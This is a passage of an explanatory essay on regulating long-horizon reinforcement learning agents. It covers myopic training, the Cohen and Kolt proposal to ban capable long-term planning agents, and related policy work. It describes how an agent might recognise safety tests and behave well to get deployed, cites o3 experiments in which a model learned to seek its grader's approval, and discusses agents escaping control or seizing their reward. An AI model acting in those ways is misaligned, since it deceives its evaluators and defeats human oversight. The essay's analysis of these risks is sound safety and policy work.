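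These objections cast more doubt on the measured task lengths than on the trend toward longer tasks. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent pace of this trend to the growing share of computing power that developers devote to reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check. When the check comes at the end of a long task, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the earlier steps with the final result, so the training horizon covers the whole task. Developers therefore seem to be moving away from myopic training, although task lengths are only indirect evidence of training horizons.

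Barak and Edelman's essay was partly right, judging by the same evidence. Its claim that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is no longer true. But it was right that AI would be strongest where people can check the result. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. One remedy for slow outcomes is to wait longer before giving the reward, but that would lengthen the horizon further.

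### A proposal to restrict long-term planners

If competition favors longer horizons, governments could limit them by law. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the main example.

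The proposal is so strict because Cohen, Kolt and colleagues don't think testing can show whether such an agent is safe. A test that gave a capable agent a real opportunity to escape human control would be dangerous if the agent took it. A test with a fake opportunity works only if the agent is fooled, and Cohen said in the Center for AI Policy interview that an agent that recognized the test would behave well so that it would be deployed. We then couldn't infer anything about this agent from years of successful tests on less capable ones.

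Regulators would apply the rule by listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the computing power and type of training that could produce them. Cohen called computing power a crude proxy, but thought regulators could use it to exempt systems too small to be dangerous. He would also exempt systems that only imitate people. He accepted that the rule would stop some harmless projects, because nobody can yet separate them precisely from the dangerous ones.

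A law like this would give developers a reason to accept the drawbacks of myopia. BoMAI would presumably be legal if its episodes were short, since it doesn't plan beyond them. MONA is harder to classify, because it optimizes each action over only one step but trains the agent to carry out plans that an overseer expects to bring results much later. Regulators would have to decide whether the definition covers how developers optimize an agent or what the agent does.

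The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) repeats the objection that a system can learn from rewards without trying to get them. It adds that engineers would have little reason to build a system that did value rewards, because it would be no better at its task and might waste time looking for other sources of reward. However, the experiments on o3 suggest that training can make a model seek its grader's approval without anyone designing it to. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that every reinforcement learner seeks reward than to ignore those that do.

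Scopus, a database of research publications, lists 32 citations of the article. Other researchers have proposed regulating related properties. Osogami's *Position* (2025), which cites the article, proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Boddy and Joseph's *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and controlling an agent's agency separately from its intelligence. Cohen said in the interview that California's SB 1047, the most prominent AI safety bill of 2024, wasn't really about loss of control, since it targeted harms such as mass casualties and cyberattacks causing half a billion dollars in damage. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

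In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen lists myopia, pessimism and human imitation as ways to remove an agent's incentive to take control of its reward, but says that all of them appear to unavoidably make the agent less capable. He concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.
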